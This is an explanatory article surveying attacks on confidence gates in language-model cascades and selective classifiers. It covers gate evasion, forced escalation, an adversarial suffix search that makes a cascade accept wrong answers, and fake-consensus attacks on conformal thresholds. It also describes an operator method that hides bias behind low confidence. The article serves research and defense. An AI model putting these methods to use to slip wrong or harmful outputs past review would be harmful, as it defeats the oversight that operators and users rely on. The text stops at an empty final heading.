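# Exploiting confidence-based deferral and escalation in language model pipelines

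## What is a confidence gate, and who gains from fooling it?

A confidence gate is a rule that uses a confidence score to determine what happens to a machine learning model's output. The score comes from the model or from its output, and it should rise with the chance that the output is correct. If the score reaches a threshold, the system releases the output. Otherwise, the system holds the output back or passes the case on. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes content moderation at Facebook and other platforms in roughly this way, with an algorithm filtering plainly inappropriate posts and human moderators screening the rest.

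Confidence gates have a second use with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Prices for these models differ widely, so an operator can let a cheap model answer first and pay for an expensive one only when the first answer gets a low confidence score.

In both jobs the operator relies on the score to track correctness, and some people would benefit if it didn't. Gate evasion means making a wrong or harmful output score high enough for release. Forced escalation means making an ordinary input score so low that the system passes it on unnecessarily.

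### The rule and its origin

A confidence gate compares the confidence score c(x) for an input x with a threshold τ. It releases the model's output f(x) if c(x) ≥ τ, and otherwise abstains or defers. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) added a gate of this form to image classifiers, which output "don't know" when the score was below the threshold.

The idea is much older than language models. In the 1950s, C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked on machines that read printed characters, which are often smudged or worn. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) treated reading as a decision with penalties and let the machine reject a character instead of guessing. One of Chow's criteria was to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow,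 1970) set out the best rejection rule and the general relation between errors and rejections.

Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer, d to a rejection and 0 to a right answer. If an answer has probability p of being right, releasing it has an expected loss of 1 − p and rejecting it has a loss of d, so the operator should release it whenever p is at least 1 − d. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the same figure and notes that the exact value of p doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 are both above 0.8 and lead to the same decision.

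With other costs, the tolerable chance of error is (w_r − w_c)/(w_e − w_c), where w_r is the cost of rejecting, w_c the cost of a correct answer and w_e the cost of an error. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only if p is known exactly, which is impossible in practice. A working gate uses an estimate, c(x), in place of p. Chow's estimates could be wrong because of faded ink, but someone who benefits from the outcome can push a gate's estimate in the direction they choose.

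### Where the score comes from

For a language model, the nearest thing to p is the probability the model assigned to its answer. When the answer is a single label, this is one number. Geifman and El-Yaniv call it the softmax response, after softmax, the last step of a neural network, which turns raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. For longer answers, an operator can use inverse perplexity, the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens. This average can hide a low-probability token. If nineteen tokens of a twenty-token answer have probability 0.99 and the one stating the sum owed has probability 0.2, the inverse perplexity is still 0.91.

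A system can measure confidence by agreement between samples, which needs no access to probabilities. It draws several answers to the same query and scores the most common one by its share of the draws. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes Agreement-Based Cascading, which escalates according to how much an ensemble of responses agrees, and adapts it to repeated answers from one small model. An even simpler method is to ask the model in the prompt how sure it is and read off the figure or phrase it gives. AutoMix, a related method, has the model check its own answer with a few worked examples in the prompt.

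The remaining option is a separate scorer, a small model that the operator trains to predict from the query and the answer whether the answer is right. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026), a study of attacks on chains of models, calls a small language model the mainstream choice for this role.

### Where a held-back case goes

Sometimes the system gives no answer, which is called abstention. In deferral, it passes the case to another model or a person. Deferral is called escalation when that model or person is stronger, more expensive or more trusted.

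A cascade is a sequence of models ordered by cost, cheapest first. After each model except the last, a decision module, or gate, uses the query and the current answer to decide whether to stop or continue. Sun and colleagues write this decision as g(x, y), where x is the query and y is the current answer. A value of 0 means return y, and 1 means call the next model. The last model has no gate, so its answer is returned whatever its quality. The total cost is the sum of everything that ran, so a query that passes through every model costs more than the same query sent straight to the strongest one.

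A router picks the model from the query alone, before any answer exists. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the older literature on rejection, draws a close parallel by separating rejectors that filter inputs before prediction from rejectors that also look at the prediction. Filtering first avoids running the predictor on rejected inputs, but it often rejects the wrong cases because the filter cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes. An attacker writes the text that a router's choice depends on, but has only indirect control over the answer that a decision module also reads.

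Cascades of classifiers existed well before chatbots. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) applied the idea to language models sold by the token, which output free text instead of a fixed set of labels. The aim was to save money. In March 2023, a thousand input tokens cost $0.03 for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and about a 150th of that for GPT-J, a small open model. The scorer was DistilBERT, a language model far smaller than any in the cascade, trained to predict from a query and an answer whether the answer was correct. An optimiser then chose the models, their order and the thresholds to maximise accuracy within a budget.

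One of Chen and colleagues' test sets, HEADLINES, asks whether a financial headline implies that the gold price is going up, going down, staying neutral or none of these. With a budget of one fifth of GPT-4's cost, the optimiser chose GPT-J, then J1-L (a small model from the company AI21), then GPT-4. The system released GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96, otherwise J1-L's answer if that scored above 0.37, and sent the remaining queries to GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, since the cheap models were sometimes right when GPT-4 was wrong. Their better-known figure, a saving of up to 98% at matched accuracy, comes from another budget setting. The design is still current, although the models are long obsolete. The 0.37 threshold is a cut-off that happened to work on the training queries, not a probability of being correct, which would mean releasing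 answers more likely to be wrong than right.

Sun and colleagues cite products of this kind. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry uses a language model to choose between small, fast models and GPT-5 according to the query's complexity, cost and speed requirements. Sun and colleagues list it among cascades, although the behavior they describe is that of a router. Cascadeflow, an open-source product from Lemony.ai, is a true cascade in which a low-cost model answers first and a stronger model runs only if the software judges the output inadequate. The savings that Sun and colleagues cite, up to 60% for Microsoft and up to 85% for Lemony.ai, are the vendors' own figures. They are also maximums, so typical savings may be lower.

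A pipeline can also escalate to a person. Mozannar and Sontag give the example of chest X-rays, where a model could handle some cases and leave the rest to a radiologist. Their method uses samples of the expert's past decisions to learn when to defer, so it accounts for the expert's weaknesses as well as the model's.

### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose a support desk runs 10,000 queries through a gate. The gate releases 7,000 answers, of which 210 are wrong, and defers the other 3,000 queries, 1,200 of which the model would have answered incorrectly.

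| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 6,790 | 210 | 7,000 |
| Deferred | 1,800 | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| All | 8,590 | 1,410 | 10,000 |

Coverage is the share of inputs whose outputs the gate releases, here 70%. Selective risk is the error rate among released outputs, here 210 out of 7,000, or 3%. Without the gate, the error rate would be 14.1%. The gate also defers 1,800 queries that the model had answered correctly. Under the penalties used in the derivation of Chow's rule (1 for an error, 0.2 for a deferral), the total penalty is 810 with the gate, 210 for errors and 600 for deferrals, compared with 1,410 without it.

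A stricter threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers risk if the score is any good. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a network that classified about 93.5% correctly. When they set a maximum error rate of 1%, the gate released 78.6% of the test images with an error of 0.92%. When they raised the limit to 5%, it released 96%. An operator can either cap the risk and release as much as possible or fix the coverage and minimize errors, as *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes.

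Calibration is different from whether a gate works, though people often confuse the two. A score is calibrated when stated confidence matches observed accuracy over a set of inputs, so that about nine hundred of a thousand answers scored near 0.9 are right. If all 10,000 answers had the same score of 0.859, the score would be perfectly calibrated, because 85.9% of the answers are right, but useless as a gate, because it would not distinguish between answers. Conversely, halving every score in the original system along with the threshold would ruin calibration, but the gate would still send out the same 7,000 answers.

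A confidence gate needs a score that ranks wrong answers below right ones, and Geifman and El-Yaniv require nothing more of it. In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis on models that abstain, Rabanser (2025) concludes that the usual fix for a miscalibrated model cannot correct answers that are ranked too high or too low, because it rescales the scores without changing their order.

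### Two ways across the threshold

Coverage, selective risk and calibration are averages over all queries, but an attacker cares about particular cells of the table. Gate evasion moves a case from the deferred and wrong cell, where a reviewer would probably have caught the error, to the released and wrong cell. Moving 100 of the 1,200 deferred and wrong cases this way raises selective risk from 3% to 4.4%, while coverage rises only from 70% to 71%, a change that is easy to miss on a dashboard. The attacker can also turn a right answer wrong while its score stays above the threshold.

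Forced escalation moves cases from the released and right cell to the deferred and right cell. Moving 1,000 cases increases the deferral queue by a third, from 3,000 to 4,000. It also raises selective risk to 3.5%, because the same 210 wrong answers are released with fewer right ones. At the prices above, each evasion costs the desk 0.8 and each forced escalation costs it 0.2, so an attacker who wants to hurt an operator through escalation has to force many of them.

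Fraudsters are the obvious beneficiaries of gate evasion. If a refund desk pays high-scoring claims at once and sends the others to a clerk, a forged claim that scores high enough is paid without the clerk reading it. Spammers also want to avoid review, but in bulk, and they can be less careful because they lose almost nothing when a message fails and can send another variant a second later. A saboteur, perhaps a competitor, may only want the system to give wrong answers. Sun and colleagues reason that systematic errors can disrupt whatever depends on the system or erode trust in it, and that attackers may also steer forbidden requests toward the weaker models in a cascade, which are easier to manipulate.

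Forced escalation can have a milder motive. A user who pays for the cheap service may want the better model, and if the trick works, the user gets a good answer and the operator pays for it. One such query costs little, but at 2023 prices each input token cost 150 times as much at GPT-4 as at GPT-J, so if many users did this, they could wipe out the savings that justified the cascade. Saboteurs could also gain from forcing escalation. Sun and colleagues compare the repeated triggering of expensive models to a denial-of-service attack, which uses up shared resources until other users suffer. When the last stage is a team of people, the shared resource is their working time. Both motives are inferred from incentives, and Sun and colleagues do not report observed cases.

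The operator can cheat too. *Confidential Guardian* (2025), also a chapter in Rabanser's thesis, demonstrates a training method called Mirage that lowers a model's confidence in a chosen region of inputs without changing its accuracy. A lender could use something like it to turn away a disfavoured group and blame the model's uncertainty. Accuracy, the usual measure of quality, would not reveal the manipulation.

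Attackers also differ in what they know. In the white-box setting, as Sun and colleagues define it, the attacker can read the smaller models, the decision modules and the algorithm that joins them, and can therefore compute how each change to the input moves the score. This setting fits systems built from public parts. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit text and observe the response, but Sun and colleagues include response times and cost signals in what the attacker may observe. A slow reply suggests that a larger model ran, just as a fraudster who reads "we are reviewing your claim" can infer that the score fell short. The attacker then learns from each attempt which side of the threshold it landed on.

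A transfer attack falls between the two. The attacker builds a substitute for the target, uses full access to the substitute to develop an attack, and then sends the result to the real system. Separately, attacks differ in whether the attacker knows about the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack to beat it. Tests of a gate are weak if they use only attackers who don't know it is there.

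The fraudster and the saboteur usually control only their own input. Sun and colleagues study this setting and limit how far the attacker may alter the text. Such a limit also applies in practice, since a forged refund claim still has to look like a refund claim. The user who wants the better model has more freedom to alter the text, but the query must still ask the question they want answered. Some attackers can also plant documents that the system will later retrieve and read.

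## Why do thresholds set on ordinary inputs fail against chosen ones?

An operator usually sets a threshold by running a sample of past queries through the model, checking the answers and finding the confidence score above which few are wrong. Statistical theory can then bound the error rate among future released answers. But the bound applies to an average over queries like those in the sample, and an attacker can send different ones.

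### What the guarantee promises

Geifman and El-Yaniv worked out one such bound. The operator chooses a target risk r* and a small failure probability δ, and supplies examples with known answers. Their procedure looks for a threshold that satisfies

Pr{R(f, g) > r*} < δ,

where R(f, g) is the selective risk of model f behind gate g. The probability refers to the draw of the examples, since an unlucky sample can make a bad gate look good.

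The proof uses the number of errors in the sample to bound the true selective risk. If that risk is b at some threshold, each released example has probability b of being wrong, and the number of errors follows a binomial distribution. The larger b is, the less likely a small number of errors becomes. The procedure finds the b at which the probability of seeing as few errors as observed, or fewer, is δ, and uses that b as the upper bound. Suppose the support desk's 10,000 queries were such a sample, and 210 of the 7,000 released answers (3%) were wrong. For a single fixed threshold and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 3.7%. The full procedure tries several thresholds and splits δ among them, which loosens the bound a little.

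The proof assumes that the sample and the future queries are drawn independently from one distribution. It needs this assumption for the b behind the sample's errors to also describe next month's errors. An attacker can choose queries from any distribution, so the proof doesn't apply to those queries.

Suppose 200 hostile queries arrive on top of the usual 10,000, and the gate releases a wrong answer to every one. The desk now releases 7,200 answers, of which 410 are wrong, so selective risk rises from 3% to 5.7%. That exceeds the 3.7% bound, but someone watching a dashboard could mistake the rise for a bad week. Selective risk on the hostile queries alone is 100%. With only 20 hostile queries, overall risk would be 3.3%, within the bound, even though the gate would still release a wrong answer to every hostile query.

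### Exchangeability

Conformal prediction methods give similar guarantees under a slightly weaker condition. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024) applies them to language models, measuring confidence by how well sampled answers agree, with the model itself judging their similarity. The paper proves a limit on the rate of hallucinations, meaning invented or nonsensical answers. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) explains that the threshold is set using question-and-answer pairs drawn from the true data distribution.

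The weaker condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the examples is equally likely. Suppose we have 99 held-out questions and one new one, and we give each a higher score the less probability the model gave to the correct answer. If the hundred questions are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest scores. An operator who keeps every answer scoring at or below the 90th lowest held-out score will therefore keep the correct answer 90% of the time. The proof in *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses this step. An attacker who searches for a question that the model handles badly can put it at rank 100 every time.

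*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) shows that when exchangeability fails, the guarantee drops by at most a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance measures how much the data's distribution changes when the new point trades places with a held-out one. The bound is useful for slow drift, where the distances are small. But if the attacker's questions would never occur in ordinary traffic, each distance is 1. With 99 equally weighted held-out questions, the bound then allows a loss of 99 percentage points from a guarantee of 90%, which leaves no guarantee at all.

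Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, showed what this looks like with language models. They set thresholds while four open models answered multiple-choice questions alone, then showed the models a fabricated conversation in which other models all named the same wrong option. The system keeps every option whose probability clears the threshold. The correct option was in that set 90% of the time without the conversation and 74% with it. (Conformal papers call this share coverage too, although it isn't the share of inputs that a gate releases.)

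An attacker who picked targets did more damage with less traffic. Hu and Su combined the four models into one system and attacked only the 10% of questions on which it reported the least confidence. Picking these questions doesn't require knowing the answers. The rate on them fell from 92.2% to 51.9%, while the overall rate fell only from 90.1% to 86.0%.

They also tested a gate that acts when the set contains a single option and otherwise escalates to a person. Among the questions where the fake conversation turned a right answer into a wrong one, the combined system released the wrong answer unreviewed in 12.1% of cases. For Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model they tested, the figure was 71.4%, even though it had been the most confident model before the attack. The attack also forced many more escalations, cutting the share of all questions the combined system handled without a person from 44.6%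 to 9.2%.

The standard fix for a changed distribution is to reweight the held-out questions to resemble the new ones. It does nothing here because the questions are the same and only the surrounding text has changed. Setting the threshold on questions with the fake conversation attached restores the 90%, but the gate then acts alone on only 3.6% of questions. A guarantee for every individual input would avoid the problem, but Hu and Su cite an earlier proof that no method can give an exact one without assumptions about the data. Work on robust rejection instead assumes a limit on how far the attacker may alter an input.

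### Trying again

Repeated tries can defeat a gate that releases a wrong output on only 1% of an attacker's tries. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 50% after 69 tries and 95% after 300.

At the support desk, 300 tries would add 3% to the traffic, and about three would get through. If the gate deferred the other 297, selective risk would be 213 wrong answers out of 7,003, or 3.04%, which nobody would notice. But the clerks would have 297 extra cases, so this attacker would be easier to spot in the deferral queue than in the error rate.

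In practice, tries rarely have equal chances of success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses the general formula 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for the chance of at least one unwanted output, where pᵢ is the chance that query i produces one. For a given average pᵢ, equal chances are the best case for the operator. If three of 300 variants always work and the others never do, the average is still 1%, but an attacker who tries them all is certain to succeed. Jones and colleagues also found that the largest pᵢ grows predictably with the number of queries, so a test on a thousand queries understates the worst case among a hundred thousand. Their forecasts assume that users draw queries from a fixed distribution and don't adapt.

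The 95% figure assumes that tries are independent. If they aren't, the true figure may be lower or higher. If the model and gate are deterministic, sending the same claim 300 times counts as only one try. Success may also depend on the type of claim a fraudster has. Suppose half of all fraudsters have a type that works 2% of the time and the other half have one that never works. The average is still 1% per try, but only about half of the fraudsters will succeed, even with more than 300 tries. The operator may also block an account after the tenth refusal. But an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than one who tries blindly, so 95% would be too low.

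### One network, two outputs

In a classifier, fooling the model and fooling its confidence score are nearly the same task. The network computes a raw score for each label, answers with the highest-scoring label, and uses that label's softmax response as the confidence score. If an attacker raises a wrong label's score just above the right one's, the wrong answer comes out with low confidence and the gate holds it back. If the attacker keeps pushing the input in the same direction, the confidence rises too. A separate scorer, like the small model in FrugalGPT, makes this harder, but the attacker can still influence it because it also reads the query.

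An attacker can also change the confidence score without changing the answer. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that does this to image classifiers. For each image, it computes a small pixel change that would raise the model's confidence, then applies that change if the answer is wrong and the reverse if the answer is right. If the step is big enough to alter the label, the attack halves it and tries again. The attack combines gate evasion, by raising confidence in wrong answers, with forced escalation, by lowering confidence in right ones, and leaves accuracy unchanged.

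They tested it on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They had white-box access to the EfficientNet network and made changes of at most 0.005 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Nearly all of the most confident 20% of answers were wrong, though accuracy stayed at 77.67%. For the support desk, the equivalent worst case would put all 1,410 wrong answers at the top of the ranking. The gate would still release 7,000 answers and the model would still be right 85.9% of the time, but selective risk would be 20%.

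The attack also worked on a network it wasn't developed on. Galil and El-Yaniv developed changes of the same size on ten substitute networks and tested them on EfficientNet. Its selective risk, averaged over all possible thresholds, rose from 6.9% to 18.5%. Ensembles held up better than single networks, though not well.

SelectiveNet is a classifier with a separate output, trained alongside the label, that decides whether to release an answer, so it is a useful test of whether a dedicated confidence output helps. On CIFAR-10, the attack raised the error rate among released answers from 0.67% to 7.72% when it targeted that output, and to 8.29% when it targeted the ordinary softmax score, presumably because both outputs share the same underlying network.

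The attack works only if the attacker knows, or can guess well, which answers are right. The figures also don't carry over to text, because pixels can change by tiny amounts, while a forged refund claim changes by whole words.

### Far from the training data

An attacker can sometimes use an input far from normal ones instead of searching for a weak spot near one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, become almost certain about inputs unlike their training data. These networks apply the function max(0, t) between layers, which divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the raw scores are linear functions of the input plus a constant.

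When almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one linear region of the network, where the gaps between the raw scores grow in proportion to the multiplier. Softmax depends exponentially on those gaps, so confidence tends to 1. With two labels, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two labels have the same linear part in any region. Temperature scaling, a common calibration fix that divides all the raw scores by a constant, only delays the effect. A reject threshold below 1 doesn't help either, because the confidence eventually passes it.

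For a network trained on CIFAR-10, multiplying random noise by about 8 was typically enough to produce 99.9% confidence. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the scaled noise is no longer a valid image and the theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs. But when Hein and colleagues moved the scaled noise back into the valid range, the network still had confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the resulting images.

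They then trained networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise that an optimiser had adjusted to raise the score. This cut mean confidence on the adjusted noise from 1.000 for all four ordinary networks to 0.162 or lower, with little change in ordinary test error. Scaling up the input still worked, but on CIFAR-10 it took a multiplier of 45 instead of 8. Changing the architecture can do more. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class rules out arbitrarily high confidence.

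The theorem doesn't cover the language models in a cascade, because words can't be multiplied by eight and the models' attention layers aren't piecewise linear. But it does show that a confidence threshold can fail completely on strange inputs even if it performs very well on familiar ones.

### Thresholds that keep learning

If a fixed threshold fails because the traffic changes, an operator can keep adjusting it. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) gives a guarantee for this approach that requires neither independence nor exchangeability. In each round, an adversary who knows everything that happened before picks a question and its correct answer. The system then draws a threshold at random, with probabilities that depend on past results, and either answers or abstains. If it answers, it gets a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. That rating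 applies to every threshold that would have released the answer, so the system learns about many thresholds at once.

Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, selective risk exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. The proof allows the adversary to adapt but assumes it can't see the current threshold draw. The bound becomes meaningless if the abstention rate approaches 100%. With 1,000 candidate thresholds, 70% coverage and 95% certainty, the formula allows an excess of about 10.5 percentage points after 30,000 queries and 1.8 after a million. A desk aiming for 3% could therefore be 95% certain only of staying below 13.5% over its first 30,000 queries.

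The measured results were better than that worst case. In one experiment, over 15,000 rounds, an AI agent read the system's past decisions and chose questions to defeat it. The agent began with only hard questions, which made the system abstain more. It then mixed in easy questions on which the system had low confidence and hard ones on which the system was overconfident. Selective risk still ended below the 20% target.

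The guarantee is still an average, now over the whole stream. Lee and colleagues mixed two question sets with a target error rate of 10%, and the rate among released answers was about 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. A small group of hostile queries can likewise have a high error rate while the average stays on target. When hostile queries push the average up, the system raises its threshold for everyone and abstains more often for honest users.

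Relying on thumbs-down feedback is an even bigger weakness in a refund desk. The theorem limits errors as measured from that feedback, and a fraudster who has just received money for a forged claim has no reason to complain. The system would count the payment as a correct answer and become more likely to release the next one.

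## Can an attacker make a cascade accept a wrong answer?

To make a cascade return a wrong answer, an attacker has to make the small model answer wrongly and make the decision module accept that answer instead of calling a stronger model. Sun and colleagues did both by adding a few tokens to the end of each query. In one of their cascades, accuracy fell from 78% to 21%, while the strong model alone still got 63% of the same altered queries right.

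### Why one target isn't enough

The stage at which a cascade stops determines both its answer and its cost. Sun and colleagues define the stopping stage s as the first stage at which the decision module chooses to stop, or the last stage if no module does. The cascade returns the answer of model s, and the query costs

Cost(x) = Σᵢ₌₁ˢ (cᵢ + dᵢ),

where cᵢ is the cost of running model i and dᵢ is the cost of running its decision module. (The last model has no module, so its dᵢ is zero.) An attacker who wants wrong answers needs the cascade to stop early on a mistake. An attacker who wants to inflate the bill needs s to be as large as possible.

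The simplest attacks target a single component. Sun and colleagues tried them on a two-stage cascade in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answers first and Phi-3-medium, a much larger Microsoft model, handles the escalated queries. The decision module is BERT, a close relative of the DistilBERT scorer in FrugalGPT. They used 200 test headlines from the same gold-price dataset as Chen and colleagues.

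| Attack on the GPT-2 cascade | Accuracy | Share escalated | Token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 55% | 13.4 |
| Random tokens added | 69.5% | 69% | 16.8 |
| Aimed at GPT-2 only | 69% | 72% | 20.2 |
| Aimed at the decision module only | 46.5% | 45% | 15.2 |
| Aimed at both, p = 0 | 23% | 21% | 7.3 |
| Aimed at both, p = 0.2 | 41% | 37.5% | 14.6 |
| Aimed at both, p = 1 | 63% | 84.5% | 22.5 |
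| None, Phi-3-medium alone | 76% | 100% | 25.2 |

Token cost is an index rather than a price. It is the number of tokens multiplied by fixed rates and by the size of the model that handled them, divided by the length of the query. The setting p is part of the joint attack and is explained below.

Attacking GPT-2 alone reduced the cascade's accuracy no more than adding random tokens did. GPT-2 made more mistakes, but the undamaged BERT gate escalated 72% of queries instead of 55%, and Phi-3 corrected many of the errors.

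The attack on the decision module tried to reverse it, so that the cascade would accept GPT-2's wrong answers and escalate its right ones. GPT-2 was already right on 48% of the headlines, so a perfectly reversed module would accept its wrong answers on the other 52% and send the 48% to Phi-3, which gets most of them right. The measured accuracy of 46.5% is about what such a module would produce, and it could fall much further only if GPT-2 also made new mistakes.

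### Moving the gate without repairing the error

The joint attack builds a suffix in rounds of two phases each. In the prediction phase, the attacker searches for tokens that push the small model away from the correct answer. In the decision phase, the attacker appends tokens that push the decision module toward stopping or continuing. The search uses the models' gradients to find promising token swaps, trying up to 512 candidates per step for at most 300 steps per phase. Two rounds with two tokens per phase give a suffix of eight tokens, although the paper elsewhere gives a default of 20.

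The phases interfere with each other because the small model reads the whole suffix. Tokens chosen to move the decision module may also change the small model's answer, possibly back to the right one. The decision phase therefore first looks for tokens that leave the answer exactly as it was. If it finds none, it allows the answer to change as long as a wrong one stays wrong. If that also fails, it ignores the answer and moves the module as far as it can. When Sun and colleagues removed these priorities, the cascade was more accurate and cheaper to run, so the priorities do help the attacker.

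The attacker still has to choose between lowering accuracy and raising cost, because sending a wrong answer to the strong model costs more but may correct it. The target pass rate p sets this balance. If the small model is still right after the prediction phase, the attack always tries to escalate. If it is wrong, the attack tries to escalate with probability p and otherwise tries to stop at the small model. At p = 0, every wrong answer should stop at the small model, and at p = 1, every query should escalate.

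The setting p = 0.2 would worry an operator who mainly monitors cost, because on the gold headlines it cut accuracy from 78% to 41% while raising token cost by only 9%, from 13.4 to 14.6.

The attacker also needs to know the correct answer, because the search works by moving the small model away from it. A fraudster submitting a forged refund claim knows that the correct decision is to refuse it, but a saboteur attacking a question-answering service would have to know the answers in advance.

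### How widely it worked

Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades, 23 with two stages and ten with three, using 12 model architectures and nine datasets. The tasks included sorting news, answering questions and solving arithmetic word problems. They used 200 test queries per dataset and averaged most results over three runs. With so few queries, a difference of two or three points means little, but most of the drops are far larger.

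In the GPT-2 cascade at p = 0, accuracy fell on all five datasets, from 61.5–82% to 16.5–24%. A better small model didn't reliably help. With Qwen2.5-3B in front of Phi-3.5-MoE, accuracy on news topics fell from 91.5% to 25.5%, a bigger drop than in the GPT-2 cascade. On CommonGen, where the model must write a sentence containing a given set of words, accuracy fell from 93% to 52.5%.

The paper's largest claimed accuracy drop, 84.6%, is a relative loss. The text attributes it to a two-stage cascade, but the only matching result comes from a three-stage cascade on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, where accuracy fell from 81% to 12.5%. The largest relative loss in a two-stage cascade under direct attack was 81%, also on SQuAD 2.0, where accuracy fell from 84% to 16%.

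Sun and colleagues also report that cascades under attack answered harmful requests more often than their strong model did alone.

### Splitting the error by stopping stage

Every query stops at exactly one stage. If Sᵢ is the event that the cascade stops at stage i, its error rate is

P(cascade wrong) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ and model i wrong).

The last model's own error rate splits over the same events:

P(model l wrong) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ and model l wrong),

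where l is the number of stages. Queries that reach the last stage get the same answer either way, so they cancel when we subtract one sum from the other. What remains is

P(cascade wrong) − P(model l wrong) = Σᵢ₌₁ˡ⁻¹ P(Sᵢ) × [P(model i wrong | Sᵢ) − P(model l wrong | Sᵢ)].

So the cascade differs from its strong model only on queries that stop early. The difference depends on how many stop early and how much worse the earlier model is on them.

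Sun and colleagues report enough results for the GPT-2 cascade to estimate each part. GPT-2's accuracy fell from 48% to 16%. The decision module's accuracy, presumably the share of queries on which it stops after a right answer or escalates after a wrong one, fell from 86.5% to 18%. Combining these with the shares escalated gives the counts below. The paper gives the accuracy under the same attack as 21% in one place and 23% in another without explaining the difference, so the counts, which use 21%, may be off by a few headlines.

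| Out of 200 headlines | No attack | Attack at p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped at GPT-2, right | 80 | 13 |
| Stopped at GPT-2, wrong | 10 | 145 |
| Escalated, Phi-3 right | 76 | 29 |
| Escalated, Phi-3 wrong | 34 | 13 |
| Errors Phi-3 would have made on those that stopped at GPT-2 | 14 | 61 |

The attack raised the first stage's coverage from 45% to 79% and its selective risk from 11% to 92%. GPT-2 made 145 of the 158 errors the cascade returned under attack. Phi-3 alone would have made 74 errors, so the cascade added 84, which raised the error rate by 42 percentage points.

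Both parts of the formula changed. Fooling BERT increased the number of headlines that stopped at GPT-2, so that most of them did. That alone would have done no harm, since GPT-2 did slightly better than Phi-3 on the headlines that stopped there before the attack. But the attack also fooled GPT-2, and on the 158 headlines that stopped there under attack, its error rate was 53 points higher than Phi-3's.

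### Is the strong model always better?

Sun and colleagues use the same equation to argue that a cascade makes more errors than its strong model even without an attack. They assume that the last model is at least as accurate as each earlier model on the queries that stop at that earlier model, and strictly more accurate for at least one stage. They call this condition mild.

The paper's clean results contradict the argument that a cascade does worse than its strong model. Without an attack, the GPT-2 cascade got 78% of the 200 headlines right and Phi-3 alone got 76%, so GPT-2 must have made four fewer mistakes on the headlines it didn't defer than Phi-3 would have made on them. A difference of four headlines could be luck. But of the paper's 20 two-stage cascades of open models, four beat their strong model on clean queries and two tied with it. All six had Phi-3-medium as the strong model,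 so they aren't independent evidence. When the strong model was clearly better, as with Phi-3.5-MoE at 91%, every cascade did worse than it, as the argument predicts.

Older evidence also supports this. Chen and colleagues' cascade beat GPT-4 on the gold headlines, and on about 6% of them GPT-J was right and GPT-4 was wrong.

*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a study of when cheaper models are worth using, notes that people who build cascades generally assume the big model is better on every query. It tested three cascades on the hardest questions of MATH, a collection of competition-style problems, with Qwen3 235B as the strong model. As that assumption predicts, two of the cascades did worse, ignoring delays, than sending everything straight to Qwen3 once a mistake cost more than about $0.10. The third, with Llama 3.1 405B answering first, beat Qwen3 alone in most scenarios, even when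 a mistake cost $10,000. The paper attributes this to Llama's skill at judging its own answers, but acknowledges that the results may be biased in Llama's favor because Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the experiment.

The same paper proves a formula for a two-stage cascade that holds whichever model is better:

e = (1 − r)·e_small + r·e_strong + Cov(D, E_strong) − Cov(D, E_small).

Here e is the cascade's error rate, r is the share of queries it escalates, and e_small and e_strong are the models' error rates on all queries. D is 1 when the cascade escalates a query, and E_small and E_strong are 1 when the corresponding model gets it wrong. The terms with r give the error rate of a gate that escalates the same share of queries at random. The covariances measure how much better or worse the real gate does than random escalation. A useful gate has a large Cov(D, E_small) because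 it mostly escalates the small model's mistakes.

Before the attack, BERT reduced the GPT-2 cascade's error rate to 22%, almost 15 points below the 36.6% that random escalation at the same rate would have given. Under attack, the cascade's error rate was 79%, about five points above the 74.1% that random escalation would have given.

### What the attack does to the bill

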